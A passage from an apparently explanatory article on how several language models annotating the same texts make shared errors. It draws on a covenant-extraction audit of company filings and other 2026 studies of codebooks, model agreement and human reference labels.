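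Counting exhibits changed the historical trend much more. Filings from the early 2000s included loan agreements as exhibits about twice as often as later ones, and were less likely to state the limit in the main body. Ignoring exhibits therefore made covenants look too rare in the early years and exaggerated the later rise by about two thirds. A researcher who watched only the agreement rate would have had little warning of this error.

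When exhibits counted, Cohen's kappa rose for all six pairs of models, while Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic, fell for all six.

Some shared rules do affect disagreement. One of the pipeline's checks discards a limit if the model tags the governing contract as something other than debt, such as a regulator's capital requirement. Turning it off reduced disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points, because the models applied the tag very differently. The smaller Gemma model tagged a limit as regulatory capital in 1,233 filings, and Qwen did so in 266.

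Even this check caused some shared errors. It changed all four models' answers from yes to no on 56 filings that did state a debt covenant. A newer Qwen model, which Gun ran later with the check still on, answered yes on 41 of them, so adding it to the ensemble would have exposed most of these errors. Adding models would have exposed a much smaller share of the errors caused by excluding exhibits. All four original models switched from no to yes on 310 filings when exhibits counted, but two additional models had also answered no on 270 of those when exhibits were excluded.

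### What the full filings contained

Changing a rule shows which answers depend on it, but not which are right. To check the answers, Gun drew random samples from groups of filings that the four models had answered the same way. Two outside models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read 420 filings in full, including the debt exhibits. They decided whether each filing stated a qualifying limit, and they quoted the clause.

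| Answers of the four models, with exhibits counted | Filings read | Filings with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| All no, because the keyword rules selected no text | 40 | 0 |
| All no, with a debt exhibit attached | 60 | 11 |
| All no, without a debt exhibit | 120 | 5 |
| Divided | 60 | 48 |
| All yes | 140 | 138 |

All four models had therefore missed a limit in 16 of the 220 filings they unanimously called negative. The sample over-represents filings with exhibits. After correcting for this and including known misses from the contract check, Gun estimated that 5.2 per cent of unanimous negatives were wrong (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 9.2 per cent).

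These misses amount to about 3.7 per cent of all filings. About 31 per cent of filings state a qualifying limit, so roughly one qualifying filing in eight gets no flag from any of the four models. Accepting every filing that at least one model flags would still miss these.

Gun traced all 16 misses to rules that the models shared:

- In eight, the clause was of a kind that Gun's definition included but the prompt did not ask the models to record as a covenant limit. Most of these clauses gave a trigger level, such as one that brings a covenant into force.
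- In five, the clause lay outside the passages that the keyword rules selected.
- In two, the limit was a formula, and the pipeline counted only limits that it could convert to a number.
- In one, all four models had found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break. The check that matches quotations to the source text rejected all four quotations.

Half of these misses occurred because Gun's definition and prompt do not match, so the models may have followed their instructions correctly. Counting only plain maintenance tests, which a borrower must meet at every testing date, lowers the estimated error rate among unanimous negatives to about 1 per cent. The size of the shared error therefore depends heavily on what the researcher wanted to measure.

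Disagreement exposed roughly half to two thirds of an average model's errors in the audit, before allowing for sampling error. The models disagreed on about 11 per cent of filings, and the average model's errors in that group amounted to between 3 and 8 per cent of all filings, depending on how many of its positive answers on those filings were right. All four models were wrong together on another 3.7 per cent of all filings.

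### Outside readers that are also language models

The outside readers worked without the pipeline's keyword rules, prompt or checks. They gave the same answer on 410 of the 420 filings, and Gun settled the other ten. But both readers are also language models and may share errors. The estimate of 5 per cent is too low if both overlooked a limit that the four models had also missed, and too high if both counted a clause that doesn't qualify. The second mistake is easier to catch because the readers quoted each clause they counted.

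In a small check, Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Thirty of the clauses had a settled answer. Gun agreed with it on 24, contradicted it on two and left four undecided.

Other comparisons show that such readers make mistakes, including shared ones. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun 2026), a companion study, compared two models with two human readers on whether 100 replacement quotations kept the original meaning. The models agreed on 86, but both humans had chosen a different answer on six of those. In the covenant audit, the Anthropic reader contradicted the unanimous answer of twelve other models on 11 sampled documents in a related, broader task. Gun examined the 11 and found that the reader was wrong on seven and right on two, while the other two were unclear.

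The 16 misses are better supported than the estimated total because they rest on quoted clauses that Gun could trace to particular rules. The total also depends on the readers having overlooked nothing.

### Three models with one tutoring codebook

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) compared three models with human annotators on 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons in which a student had given an unsatisfactory answer. The task was to choose one of five reasons for the answer, such as uncertainty, a procedural slip or a conceptual gap, or "not applicable" if the transcript gave too little evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 received the same prompt, 17 worked examples and codebook (written rules for assigning labels).

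Any two of the three models agreed at a kappa between 0.76 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each model's agreement with the human reference labels was lower, between 0.52 and 0.60. The models' majority vote scored 0.57 against those labels, below the best single model's 0.60.

The models tended to make the same error. When they mislabelled items from any other category, they most often called them conceptual gaps. The human reference had 21 "not applicable" labels, while each model used that label for only 9 or 10 per cent of the items. In one excerpt, a student correctly stated two intermediate facts before the recording became unclear partway through a division, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

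The models' scores of 0.52 to 0.60 were measured against uncertain reference labels. The two human annotators had an initial kappa of 0.59 and settled 29 disputed items by discussion, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the annotators had first matched each other. Noise in the human labels alone could make models agree more with one another than with the reference. Random noise would not easily explain why all three models used "not applicable" so rarely, but they may have assigned diagnoses on less evidence than the annotators required.

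Cohn and colleagues also gave every model the same codebook, prompt and examples, so their results cannot separate the effect of shared instructions from that of similar training.

### Finding a shared cause by changing the instructions

A benchmark with known answers can show how often models make the same mistake. Auditors can also change one part of the pipeline and see which mistakes disappear. Tai and Li (2026) did this in *When F1 Is Not Enough* with a codebook for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories.

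Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4 made many of their errors on the same reports. Of 50 reports with the reference label "assassination", Llama put nine in "other", and Gemma mislabelled eight of those nine. The codebook defined "other" mainly by what the category excluded. It also allowed "assassination" for a body with bullet wounds, even if nothing in the report suggested that the killer had singled out the victim.

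Tai and Li rewrote both entries and tested them on new reports. They scored the models with F1, which falls when a model misses real cases of a category or adds false ones. The score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.46 to 0.51 for Gemma, so the old wording had contributed to both models' errors. But a shared codebook does not affect every model in the same way. In a second project, a clarification aimed at Gemma's mistakes improved Gemma's score on the target category but lowered Llama's.

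Disagreement can help locate unclear instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people apply the same codebooks to 14 political science tasks. The models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts that divided the people as on texts that did not. Clarifying one codebook raised agreement among the people from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale like kappa's, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the people.

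In a working project on tutoring transcripts, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement among six models to choose cases for expert review (*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*). The models applied an early codebook, and two experts then labelled and explained 120 disputed cases, which took each of them about three hours. After a model revised the codebook using those explanations, the accuracy of the six models' combined labels rose from 53.4 to 64.9 per cent. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with the codebook that the experts had refined over six months. The experts already had months of practice when they explained the disputed cases, so the total effort was greater than three hours each.

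This method works on instructions that different models interpret differently. It would not have found Gun's problem with exhibits, because the rule that left out exhibits was clear and every model's output followed it.

### Error rates in other pipelines

These pipelines are not a random sample, so their results do not show how often shared instructions or inputs cause errors elsewhere. Even within one pipeline, the rate of such errors can vary greatly between questions. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract 22 items of information from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging, using the same prompt and the same converted text.

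The annotators were unanimous on 910 items, of which 43, or 4.7 per cent, were wrong in meaning. Requiring an exact match with the reference raised the count to 129, so two thirds of the apparent shared errors were only differences in form. Under the exact-match requirement, unanimous answers were wrong 3 per cent of the time on simple items, 27 per cent on moderately complex ones and 62 per cent on the most complex, although the last figure rests on only 21 answers. The overall rate of errors in meaning is similar to Gun's estimate for covenants, but it would change with a different mix of items.

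Unanimous negatives can also be reliable. In the companion study, Gun used the same four models to look for economic shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis, in the same collection of filings. An outside model read 40 "risk factors" sections in which all four had found no current or past shock, and it found none either. Gun tested the outside model by inserting passages describing qualifying shocks into 17 of the sections, all of which it found. With a sample of 40, the true error rate could still be as high as 9 per cent.

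Those 40 answers cover only one section of each filing. When Gun added two more sections, the share of filings that one model flagged for a named shock rose from 34 to 46 per cent. All four models can therefore be right about the section they read and still miss a shock that the company reports elsewhere in the filing.
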